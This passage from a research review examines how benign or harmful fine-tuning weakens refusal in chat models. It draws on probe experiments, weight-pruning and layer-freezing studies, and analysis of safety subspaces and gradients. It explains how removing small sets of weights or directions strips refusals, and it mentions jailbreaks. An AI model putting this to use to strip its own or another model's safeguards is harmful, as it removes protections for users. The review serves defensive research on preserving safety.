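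For each original chat model, the researchers fitted linear probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, with a separate probe for every layer and each of the two token positions. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. They chose the weights so that harmful requests scored high and harmless ones low. They then applied the probes, without refitting them, to the fine-tuned models' states for 288 other requests of each kind.

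A frozen probe tests whether the harmfulness signal is still in the same direction in the residual stream as it was in the original model. If fine-tuning moved the signal to another direction, a new probe fitted to the fine-tuned model's states would perform as well as before, even though any later layer that still relied on the old direction would fail to detect the signal.

A common measure of such a probe is the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. In the original models it was at least 0.998 at both positions. A number so close to 1 hardly moves when the two groups drift towards each other, so Cao and colleagues also measured the distance between the groups, relative to the spread within them:

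$$d' = \frac{\bar s_{\text{harmful}}-\bar s_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}.$$

Here $\bar s$ is the mean probe score of a group, and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the pooled standard deviation of the scores within the two groups. A retention of 1 means the frozen probe separates the groups as well as before, and 0.5 means half of the separation is left. Each model's figure is the median over the layers between 50% and 95% of its depth.

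### Where the separation shrinks

At the request's last token, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. In the models whose refusals weakened, the hidden states at that token did move, by a median of about half the original distance between the harmful and harmless means. This movement did not bring the two groups together along the probe's direction.

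At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 in the 84 models whose harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 points, and 0.87 in the other 54. Models whose compliance had risen more retained less separation, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all the models. The same correlation was 0.16 at the end of the request. For all eight chat models, every fine-tuned version with weakened refusals had lower retention at the template's last token than every version that had kept its refusals.

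The loss came almost entirely from harmful requests moving towards the harmless ones, which stayed where they were along the probe's direction. With the original threshold, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this token in the models with weakened refusals, but never flagged a harmless one. It still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.981.

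*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a similar pattern after fine-tuning on small amounts of harmful data. In 72 tests, a frozen probe ranked requests with an AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995, but its original threshold gave an accuracy of 60% or less in 49 of them.

The same split appears along directions defined in earlier work. In the models with weakened refusals, the harmful and harmless groups kept a median of 0.43 of their separation along the original refusal direction, compared with 0.88 in the models whose refusals held. Along the harmfulness direction, the figure was 1.01 for both sets of models. Cao and colleagues cite a similar observation from *DataShield* (2026) that, in one model, training on harmless examples moved a direction tied to compliance further than one tied to harmfulness.

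The refusal direction can also change during fine-tuning. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) recomputed it while three models trained on a mixture of reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue. It moved steadily away from the original direction, with the largest change in the first epoch. This may explain part of the loss measured with a frozen probe. Cao and colleagues also fitted new probes to the fine-tuned models. Where refusals had weakened, retention at the template's last token was 0.67 with the new probes, compared with 0.38 with the frozen probe. Refitting thus removes roughly half of the measured loss.

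The loss at this token begins well before the final layer. Models with weakened refusals diverge from those without between 30 and 69% of the way through the layers, depending on the chat model. Some difference at the final layer is expected, because a model that answers a request it used to refuse must produce a different first word. The earlier divergence suggests that the difference arises while the model is still processing the request, not only when it converts its final state to a word.

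### One request before and after training

One of the harmful requests asked for a list of tools for scraping email addresses. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined most of the harmful requests, but a version fine-tuned on Alpaca answered this one with a numbered list. Cao and colleagues scaled the probe scores so that 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. At the end of the request, the score was 0.84 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after. At the template's last token, it was 0.65 before fine-tuning and 0.01 after, which is close to the average for harmless requests.

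Other requests show that the score doesn't fully determine whether the model refuses. A request about stealing personal information stayed at the harmful end after the same training (0.97 before, 0.99 after), and the model still refused it. The score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still advised against it. The score for the bank-robbery request fell only to 0.52, yet the model complied.

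On average, though, the score does differ between the requests a model answers and those it refuses. In the models with weakened refusals, the median score at the template's last token was 0.39 for harmful requests they answered and 0.62 for those they refused. The answered requests still scored 0.95 at the end of the request. The original model's scores poorly predicted which requests the weakened models would answer, so the drift also affected requests that had not been close to the boundary from the start.

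### Checks on the result

Every fine-tuning run changes the states at the template's last token, because it trains the model to produce new first words there. Any signal at that position might therefore fade, whether or not it relates to refusal. To control for this, Cao and colleagues fitted probes for a property unrelated to harm, namely whether a request was longer than the median of its group. The table compares this control with their other checks.

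| Median retention | End of request, refusals weakened | End of request, refusals kept | End of template, refusals weakened | End of template, refusals kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| New probe for each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Requests matched in length | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
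| Matched safe and unsafe prompts (XSTest) | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Control: length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The length signal also faded at the template's last token, even in versions whose refusals held, so some of the signal loss there is a general effect of training. But the length signal tracked refusal much less closely than the harmfulness signal did. The harmfulness probe ranked every version with weakened refusals below every version whose refusals held for all eight chat models, while the length signal did so for only two.

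The results are weaker on requests from other sources. The main harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca, so a probe could partly learn to recognise the collections. On harmful and ordinary requests from four other collections, the AUROC fell to between 0.83 and 0.96, even in the original models. At the original threshold, the probe at the end of the request detected only 27 to 51% of the harmful requests. Where refusals had weakened, retention at that position was 0.84 instead of about 1. The contrast between the two positions remained, but separation at the end of the request stayed fully intact only for requests like those used to fit the probe.

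XSTest is a harder test because it pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound alike. On this test, the loss at the template's last token was small. It was close to zero in the four Qwen3 models, where retention was between 0.94 and 1.01 after LoRA training that had weakened refusals. One possible reason is that the original models lean towards refusing both kinds of prompt, and fine-tuning reduces this tendency for both, leaving the distance between them unchanged. This is plausible because, in the original models, the probe at the template's last token also flagged 47 to 83% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that chat models often refuse. At the end of the request, the probe flagged only 1 to 6% of them.

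The harmfulness signal that survives fine-tuning may come mostly from pretraining, not from the safety training that fine-tuning can weaken. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tested three base models that had never had safety training. They separated harmful from benign prompts almost as well as the chat models made from them, with AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944 against 0.946 to 0.976. A classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained reached about 0.84. Base models answer many harmful requests despite carrying the signal, so refusal also needs something that connects the signal to the start of the answer.

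### The change comes early

Cao and colleagues also applied the probes during training, using one seed of each LoRA run. In the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusals, median retention at the template's last token was 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps and 0.45 at the end. Harmful compliance rose more slowly. Its median increase was 9 points after 25 steps and 22 points at the end. In the 18 runs that kept their refusals, retention stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 at every measurement.

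This matches the earlier findings that the first few steps do much of the damage. The internal change also comes before the change in behaviour, but that order is only weak evidence that it causes the loss of refusals. These models always wrote their most probable next token, so a refusal word could lose much of its probability before another word became more probable. Compliance would then lag behind any gradual shift in the model's probabilities, whatever caused the shift.

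### Instructions and exam questions

Like Alpaca, the instruction datasets Dolly and Code-Alpaca usually weakened refusals. On the seven models of conventional design, Dolly did so in 18 of 21 LoRA runs and Code-Alpaca in 15, with median rises in harmful compliance of 22 and 15 points. MedQA never weakened refusals. GSM8K weakened them only in OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. The three GSM8K runs on that model also had the lowest retention of any LoRA runs (0.20 to 0.23). The probe at the template's last token therefore tracks the change in refusals, even when that change is unusual for the dataset.

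The mathematics results conflict with the heavy damage that He and colleagues saw in Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on GSM8K. Asif and Amiri report that LoRA training on GSM8K also substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so greater robustness in newer models may not explain the conflict. Yet in the same Llama-3.1 model, Cao and colleagues measured 0.3% harmful compliance after GSM8K training with all three seeds, slightly below its starting rate of 0.7%.

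The choice of test requests may explain some of the disagreement. Cao and colleagues took 520 of their 720 harmful requests from AdvBench. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) found that fine-tuned models can behave safely on AdvBench and still give harmful answers to other direct requests, so it introduced a new test set. The low rates after GSM8K could therefore hide damage that other requests would reveal. The training settings also differ, and nobody has yet varied them separately from the test requests.

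### What a gradient score could detect

The probe results suggest that refusal fails after the model has represented the request as harmful, at the position where the answer begins. *When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes a similar account, in which benign fine-tuning disrupts a fragile route from the model's representations to its output. A gradient score could plausibly predict this failure. The loss on the first answer token is computed from the state at the template's last token, so every training example contributes a gradient there. An example whose gradient weakens the refusal signal at that token should score high, because its gradient should overlap with the harmful anchor's, provided the two gradients act on similar inputs.

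A large change in the model's state at the template's last token isn't enough to weaken refusals. Even in the models that kept their refusals, this state had moved by a median of 0.84 times the original distance between the harmful and harmless means. The direction of the change must therefore matter, which is the assumption behind scoring data by gradient direction. This also limits how much surprise can explain, because unexpected openings could move the state a long way without affecting refusals.

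Only harmful requests drifted along the probe's direction, which is harder to explain with the simplest version of the first-order account. If the inputs at the template's last token were nearly the same for all requests, a training step should shift the refusal signal by about the same amount for all of them. The training seems to have reduced what the model adds for harmful requests in particular, for instance by changing how much information about harm the attention layers carry forward from the request.

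The loss at the template's last token was also larger in the MLP blocks' outputs (median retention 0.37) than in the attention blocks' outputs (0.48). LoRA did not change the MLP weights, so in the LoRA runs the MLP outputs could change only because their inputs did. The direct refusal-direction part of a gradient overlap would miss this indirect effect, because it includes only changes to the matrices that write into the residual stream.

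The datasets also suggest that overlap may predict risk poorly. In Llama-2, GSM8K problems overlapped more with harmful gradients than He and colleagues' random selections did. If newer models show the same order, overlap with the harmful anchor alone would rank GSM8K as riskier than ordinary instruction data, the reverse of what Cao and colleagues mostly observed. The two-sided score might rank them correctly, but Cao and colleagues did not measure either kind of gradient overlap. They also do not claim that the change at the template's last token causes refusals to fail. Testing that would require an intervention such as activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another.

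### Safety classifiers

Benign fine-tuning can erase the separation between a model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) studied guard models, which are language models trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe before they reach a chat model. They fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples for three epochs. They measured separation as the distance between the mean states of harmful and benign prompts at the last input token, divided by the spread within the two groups. They recomputed the means after fine-tuning, so a change only in the direction separating the groups would not count as a loss.

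| Guard model | Separation before | Separation after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 0.68 | 0.00 | 85% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 0.62 | 0.47 | 5% | 15% |
| WildGuard | 0.97 | 1.01 | 35% | 5% |

Granite Guardian lost the distinction entirely, and all of its outputs became unclear, neither refusing nor complying. But in the chat models that Cao and colleagues tested, a probe could still rank requests almost perfectly, even at the template's last token. WildGuard behaved more like the chat models, since it kept the distinction but refused far less.

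Hossain and colleagues suggest that guard models are especially brittle because they concentrate the safety signal in a few directions. Three models are too few to establish this, and the measurements only partly support it. A larger share of the change fell within the safety-related directions in WildGuard than in LlamaGuard (65% against 51%), yet WildGuard lost no separation between safe and unsafe requests. The behavioural figures come from 20 prompts and a keyword search for refusals, which suits classifiers poorly. Before any fine-tuning, 90% of LlamaGuard's outputs counted as neither refusal nor compliance. Granite Guardian's collapse may reflect a numerical failure in the fine-tuned model rather than just a lost distinction between safe and unsafe requests, because the distance between its two groups and the cosine similarity of its states to the original ones were both exactly 0.00.

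## Evidence from safety-critical weights, layers and subspaces

Fine-tuning changes only a model's weights, so the shifts in its internal states must result from those changes. Researchers have found small sets of weights that a chat model needs in order to refuse, and a band of middle layers that helps it distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But the directions in which alignment training changed the weights most also matter for ordinary learning. Gradient overlap may therefore predict damage partly because examples with high overlap change the model a lot in general.

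### Weights needed for refusal

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in two Llama-2 chat models that matter for refusal and for little else. They scored every weight on harmful AdvBench requests paired with refusals:

$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|.$$

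A weight's safety score estimates how much the loss on a refusal would change if the weight became zero. The same weights were also scored for utility on Alpaca examples without safety content. Weights that scored high for utility were then excluded from those with the highest safety scores.

Removing the remaining weights, less than 3% of the total, made the models comply with nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Average accuracy on six question-answering tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before the removal. Guessing would score about 0.375, so a model could lose almost two-fifths of its margin over chance and still score about 0.5.

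Excluding the utility weights was essential. Without that step, removing the weights with the highest safety scores cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy to about 0.35, no better than guessing. The weights that matter most for refusing also matter for nearly everything else, presumably because a model needs them to write any coherent sentence, including a refusal.

Wei and colleagues repeated the search with directions instead of single weights. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of pieces, ordered by size, that each turn one input direction into one output direction. They found the main output directions for refusals and for ordinary answers, then removed only the part of the refusal directions that was perpendicular to the ordinary ones. In one setting, this raised harmful compliance from 0 to 71% and left accuracy at 0.58, separating refusals from ordinary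 abilities more cleanly than the search over single weights did. Removing just the leading refusal direction, without protecting the ordinary ones, lowered accuracy to 0.38.

Information about harm is spread across much more of the model than the weights needed for refusal. Linear probes on more than half of the attention heads distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. But removing the heads with the most accurate probes weakened refusals less than removing the selected weights did, for the same loss in the model's accuracy.

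The weight score multiplies the gradient by the weight's current value, which limits its use as a guide to fine-tuning. A weight close to zero scores close to zero even if changing it would strongly affect the loss. Fine-tuning could still change that weight and weaken refusals, so the weights whose removal would do the most damage need not be the ones with the largest gradients during fine-tuning.

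### Freezing the weights

If benign data weakens refusals by changing these weights, freezing them should prevent the damage. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples. The table shows the harmful compliance rate, which they measured by searching for refusal phrases.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
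|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped with 10 examples, possibly only because fewer weights could change. With 100 examples, it made little difference even when two-thirds of the weights were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. Frozen weights also receive different inputs when earlier weights change, as the MLP blocks did in Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs.

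This was a severe test. After fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples, He and colleagues measured only 13.0% harmful compliance, so Wei and colleagues must have trained the model more harshly, counted compliance more leniently, or both. The result shows that refusals can fail without any change to the highest-scoring weights, though those weights may still play a part when nothing is frozen.

### A band of middle layers

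Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, traced safety to a band of whole layers. According to *Surgery* (2026), they compared the model's internal vectors for normal and malicious requests at each layer to see where they diverge. They set the band's edges by scaling the weights of candidate layers and observing how this changed the model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. The band covers layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which both have 32 layers. *Surgery* reports that other methods of ranking layers largely agree that early and middle layers matter most for safety.

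Li and colleagues proposed freezing the band during fine-tuning. In their tests, this largely preserved refusals when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data or on data containing a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour). *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tested the published bands by fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples instead. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model still refused in coherent text, as a range over three seeds.

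| Model | Band | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Band frozen | As many other layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6–14 | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| Gemma-2B | 6–11 | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Freezing the band preserved few refusals, and no more than freezing other layers did. The researchers then used their own method to locate refusal. They copied the original model's complete internal state at one layer into the fine-tuned model and looked for the shallowest layer at which this restored refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this was around layer 15. When they froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the training, it broke refusal in later layers. The model still refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and the shallowest layer at which copying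 restored refusals moved to 27 or 28.

With layers 0 to 17 frozen, however, the same model kept most of its refusals after training on 10 harmful examples but lost them by 25. Benign data usually weakens refusals less than harmful data does, so Li and colleagues' success with ordinary instructions may resemble the 10-example case. A band of layers can therefore matter when fine-tuning is light, even though stronger fine-tuning can remove refusals without changing those layers.

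### What safety training changes

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied what safety training does to a model's weights. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each request combines a task with an object, as in "design a bicycle" or "design a bomb". Only the combination determines whether a request is unsafe. Safety training then taught the models to answer unsafe requests with a special token representing refusal.

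For the first weight matrix of an MLP block, let $\Delta W$ be the change that safety training made, with singular values $\sigma_i$ and input directions $v_i$ from its SVD. The quantity

$$\sigma_i\, v_i^{\top} a$$

shows how strongly the change responds to an input $a$ along direction $i$. It was large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones. Safety training had thus made a small change to the matrix that mostly left safe inputs alone. An intervention supports this reading. As the researchers scaled $\Delta W$ up from zero to its full size and beyond, the models treated unsafe inputs more and more differently, while their behaviour on safe inputs barely changed.

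Experiments on Llama-2 and Llama-3 gave similar results, but they compared base models with chat models. Chat models have also been trained for helpfulness, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of safety training.

If real chat models work this way, benign data should have little direct effect on the change that safety training made ($\Delta W$), because a training step alters a matrix's response to an input only to the extent that the training inputs resemble it. Benign fine-tuning would then have to weaken refusals mostly in another way, such as changing earlier computation so that harmful requests no longer produce the inputs that $\Delta W$ acts on. Cao and colleagues' finding that harmful requests drift towards harmless ones fits this account. Jain and colleagues similarly found that successful jailbreaks, requests designed to get around refusals, produced internal states much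 like those of safe inputs, and that $\Delta W$ hardly acted on them.

### Parameters chosen by their gradients

In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) used gradients to detect harmful requests before a model answers them. They paired each request with the answer "Sure" and computed the gradient in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then split each weight matrix's gradient into rows and columns, about 2.5 million slices in total.

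To choose the slices, they took two harmful and two harmless requests and averaged the two harmful gradients in each slice. They called a slice safety-critical if the harmful gradients' mean cosine similarity with this average exceeded the harmless gradients' by more than 1. This was true of 11.8% of the rows and 3.5% of the columns.

Passing a lower threshold would be weak evidence, because two unrelated gradients of equal length each have a cosine of 0.71 with their own average. This helps explain why 56% of rows and 73% of columns pass a threshold of 0.5. But a gap above 1 requires the harmless gradients to point, on average, away from the harmful ones, since no cosine exceeds 1.

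*GradSafe* classifies a new request by computing the cosine similarity between its gradient and the stored harmful gradients, averaged over the selected slices. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.755 on ToxicChat, a collection of real user requests, and 0.936 on XSTest, compared with 0.635 and 0.889 for the guard model Llama Guard. Four example requests were therefore enough to find a gradient pattern that many harmful requests share.

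The pattern may come from the model's tendency to refuse. With "Sure" as the answer, the gradient depends on what the model would have written instead. For most harmful requests, that is the start of a refusal, so the error at the first token is nearly the same each time. *GradSafe* may therefore largely detect requests that the model was about to refuse. This hints that gradients reflect refusal, but it doesn't show that changing the selected parameters would weaken refusals. Those parameters are safety-critical in a different sense from the weights that Wei and colleagues removed.

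### Looking for a safety subspace

Several defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that alignment training changed the weights along directions that belong to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-1B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. For each weight matrix, they computed the alignment update, which is the aligned model's weights minus the base model's, and took its SVD:

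$$\Delta_A = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}} = U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The first $k$ columns of $U$, written $U_k$, span the output directions that alignment changed most. This is the candidate safety subspace, and $P_k = U_kU_k^{\top}$ projects onto it. If $\Delta_T$ is the change from later fine-tuning, the energy-kept ratio is the share of it that lies in the subspace:

$$\mathcal{E}_k(\Delta_T) = \frac{\lVert P_k\Delta_T\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta_T\rVert_F^2},$$

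where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries.

The researchers fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems (the useful update) or 4,000 harmful examples (the harmful update). One control replaced the top $k$ singular vectors of the alignment update with $k$ of its singular vectors chosen at random, and the other used the top $k$ singular vectors of a random matrix.

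The share of an update's energy that lay in the subspace grew in proportion to $k$, at the same rate for the harmful and useful updates and for all three kinds of subspace. A subspace specific to safety would have held a larger share of the harmful update's energy than of the useful update's.

The top directions still had more effect on behaviour. The researchers added only the projected part $P_k\Delta_T$ to the aligned model. At equal energy, the top directions gave larger gains in mathematics than random ones when the data was useful, and more harmful answers when the data was harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a strong effect in these directions. Some of the differences in harmfulness are small. With three-quarters of the directions kept, Llama-3.2-1B's average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 for the top directions and 3.55 and 3.56 for the controls.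 For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 1.90 for the top directions and 1.92 and 1.83 for the controls.

In another experiment, researchers tried to filter out harm by fine-tuning models on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, then removing the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability, and removing the top directions reduced harm no more selectively than removing random ones.

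This summary leaves out differences between individual models. Keeping only the top quarter of the directions from the mixed update raised Qwen2.5-7B's harm score from 1.30 to 1.56, which is 39% of the rise under the full update, but produced only 14% of the full gain in mathematics. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same share of directions produced 16% of the rise in harm and 46% of the gain in mathematics. A subspace specific to safety should have produced a larger share of the harm than of the mathematics gain in both models.

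### Which updates resemble each other

The top directions of the alignment update might simply be the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the updates with one another. For each update, they took the fewest output directions that hold a chosen share of its energy. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ contain these directions for two updates, $k_1$ and $k_2$ of them respectively, the overlap of the two subspaces is

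$$\text{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top}Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}.$$

The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Two random subspaces of dimensions $k_1$ and $k_2$ in a $d$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $\max(k_1,k_2)/d$.

Alignment strengthens refusals and harmful fine-tuning weakens them, so if both worked through a special safety subspace, their updates should be the most similar pair. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the useful and harmful updates were the most similar. When the researchers repeated the test with base models trained only on safe answers, the useful and safety updates were the most similar pair, and the harmful update resembled the safety update far less.

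In the aligned models, the useful and harmful updates began at the same weights, which may explain part of the result. This shared starting point cannot explain the second result, because the two updates shared a starting point there too. The findings also held when the researchers examined layers separately or used DPO for the safety training.

They also found no distinct safety subspace in the models' internal states. States for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with states for mathematics problems. This is compatible with the existence of a refusal direction and with the probe results, because the refusal direction is a difference between means, and two groups can have different means even if they vary along the same main directions.

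### The rank of safety gradients

The gradients of refusal examples look more specific than the alignment update. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, meaning that a few directions account for most of them, while the gradients of ordinary tasks spread over many more. They also found that the two subspaces are often negatively correlated, and that a single example is enough to estimate the main safety direction. Their method, which removes the part of each task gradient that conflicts with the safety subspace, preserved nearly all of the original safety without lowering task performance.

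*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group, reports how concentrated a refusal example's gradient is in four models. The 20 largest singular values accounted for 86% of the gradient's energy in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 92% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 94% in Mistral-7B and 95% in Qwen2.5-7B.

Part of this concentration follows from how the gradient is computed. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of one product $\delta_t a_t^{\top}$ per token, so its rank cannot exceed the number of tokens. A short refusal has few tokens, and the model already expects most of its stock wording, so its gradient should be especially concentrated. A fair comparison with task gradients therefore needs benign examples that are as short and predictable as the refusals.

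*Safety at One Shot* also compared the directions in one refusal's gradient with those in the average gradient of a whole set of refusals. For three general refusals, the overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the model. How far this exceeds chance depends on the number of directions, because larger random subspaces overlap more. If the larger subspace covered half of all dimensions, the overlap expected by chance would be 0.5.

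A repair experiment is stronger evidence that a few directions are enough to control refusal. After fine-tuning on the SAMSum summaries, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 30.9% of harmful requests. Ten epochs of training on a single refusal lowered this to 0%, and the model's SAMSum score stayed at 71.3. That score does not measure whether the model now refused more harmless requests.

*NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients of the task loss and a safety loss had a negative inner product in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. Benign examples with a negative overlap with refusals may therefore be common, and the two-sided score ranks these examples higher.

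### Needed for refusal but not reserved for it

These findings seem to disagree about whether safety occupies a separate part of the weights, mostly because weights can be needed for refusal without being used only for refusal. Wei and colleagues found that removing the weights most important for refusal also ruined the model's other abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues' results concern whether the directions they examined are used only for refusal, and leave open whether a model can refuse without them.

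Ponkshe and colleagues' results are in some tension with those of Wei and colleagues, who found directions whose removal weakened refusals but left measured accuracy unchanged. Wei and colleagues had first excluded the directions that ordinary answers use, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues studied the top directions of the full alignment update. Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments show that these top directions are not specific to safety, but they don't rule out that some other linear subspace is.

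Their measures also cannot detect the specificity that Jain and colleagues found. The projection $P_k$ and the overlap measure both use output directions, whereas the safety change in Jain and colleagues' models was specific to certain inputs. Two updates can write into the same output directions in response to entirely different requests, and their overlap would still be 1. The overlap measure also ignores sign, so it treats an update and its exact reverse as identical.

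Sign may also explain why filtering worked for Zhang, Hu and colleagues but not for Ponkshe and colleagues. The first group removed only the components that opposed the gradients of refusals, and did so during training, whereas the second removed everything in the subspace after training, including changes that were useful for mathematics.

### What overlap may be measuring

If the most sensitive directions serve general learning, two gradients can overlap because both examples move the model along those directions. Such an overlap shows that an example has a strong effect, but not that it weakens refusals. A made-up case shows how this could distort a ranking. In it, the direction $u$ matters for all learning, and a perpendicular direction $s$ matters only for refusal. The harmful anchor is $10u+s$ and the safe anchor is $10u-s$.

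| Gradient of the benign example | Overlap with harmful anchor | Cosine with harmful anchor | Two-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5u$ | 50 | 0.995 | 0 |
| $u+s$ | 11 | 0.77 | 2 |

Only the second example affects refusal, yet the first ranks higher by overlap with the harmful anchor. Dividing by the gradients' lengths doesn't help, because the shared direction also dominates the cosine. Subtracting the safe anchor removes the shared direction and ranks the second example first. This could be one reason the one-sided ranking failed on Alpaca and Dolly while the two-sided score mostly worked. However, Reddy and colleagues' filter did better with harmful answers alone, so the shared part cannot always be this large.

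To measure how much of the prediction comes from general sensitivity, researchers could replace the harmful anchor with the average gradient of an unrelated harmless task and rank the benign examples again. If the new ranking predicted damage equally well, overlap with harmful data would have little to do with the damage.

General sensitivity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models that learn similar amounts can differ in how much their refusals weaken. Kim and colleagues' model trained on ORCA became about as helpful as the one trained on Alpaca but kept almost all of its refusals.

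## Evidence from curvature and drift during training

A benign example can weaken refusals even if its gradient doesn't overlap with that of harmful data at the start of training, because the overlap describes only the first small step. After that the gradient changes, and this curvature could bend the path of training towards parameters that refusal depends on. A recent theory gives conditions for this, but no published experiment appears to have measured it in a chat model that lost its refusals.

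### Damage as a squared distance

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) set out the theory in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They measure the loss of alignment, $\Delta u$, as the average fall in the log-probability of ideal answers, such as refusals of harmful requests. They assume that the aligned model, with parameters $\theta^*$, already gives these answers with exactly the right probabilities. The loss is then the KL divergence between the aligned model's predictions and the fine-tuned model's. For a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$,

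$$\Delta u = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta.$$

The Fisher information $F$ is a matrix that measures how much the model's output probabilities change when the parameters move slightly in each direction. The formula has no first-order term because the divergence starts at its minimum, zero. An appendix shows that the assumption about ideal answers can be weakened: the loss only has to be at least as large as the quadratic formula, up to a third-order error.

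This formula is closely related to gradient overlap. If $g(x,y)$ is the gradient of the loss on an answer $y$ that the aligned model itself would give to request $x$, then

$$\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[(g(x,y)\cdot\Delta\theta)^2\big].$$

When $\Delta\theta$ is one training step on a benign example, the right-hand side is the average squared overlap between that example and the model's own safe answers, times the square of the learning rate. Unlike the two-sided score, the squared overlap has no sign, so an update that makes refusals more likely counts as much as one that makes them less likely.

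### Why a random update should do little harm

Suppose that $d$ directions account for nearly all of this sensitivity in a model with $n$ parameters. A random update then puts, on average, a share $d/n$ of its squared length into them. For 100 sensitive directions among the 6.7 billion of Llama-2-7B, the share is about 0.0000015%. Springer and colleagues derive an expected loss of $\eta^2\,\text{Tr}(F)/2n$ for a random update of length $\eta$, where the trace $\text{Tr}(F)$ is the total sensitivity across all directions. By this reasoning, fine-tuning on an unrelated task should be almost harmless.

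The result assumes that the total length of the weight change is fixed. Kim and colleagues removed refusals with random noise, but they added it to weights throughout the model, so the noise's squared length grew with $n$ and cancelled the $n$ in the formula.

Fine-tuning updates also aren't random. Springer and colleagues point out that benign data can weaken refusals within a few steps and that the damage varies greatly from one dataset to another, neither of which random updates would explain. They see two ways for fine-tuning to reach the sensitive directions. The first gradient may already point partly along them, or the update may start out perpendicular to them and turn toward them later.

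### How the path can turn

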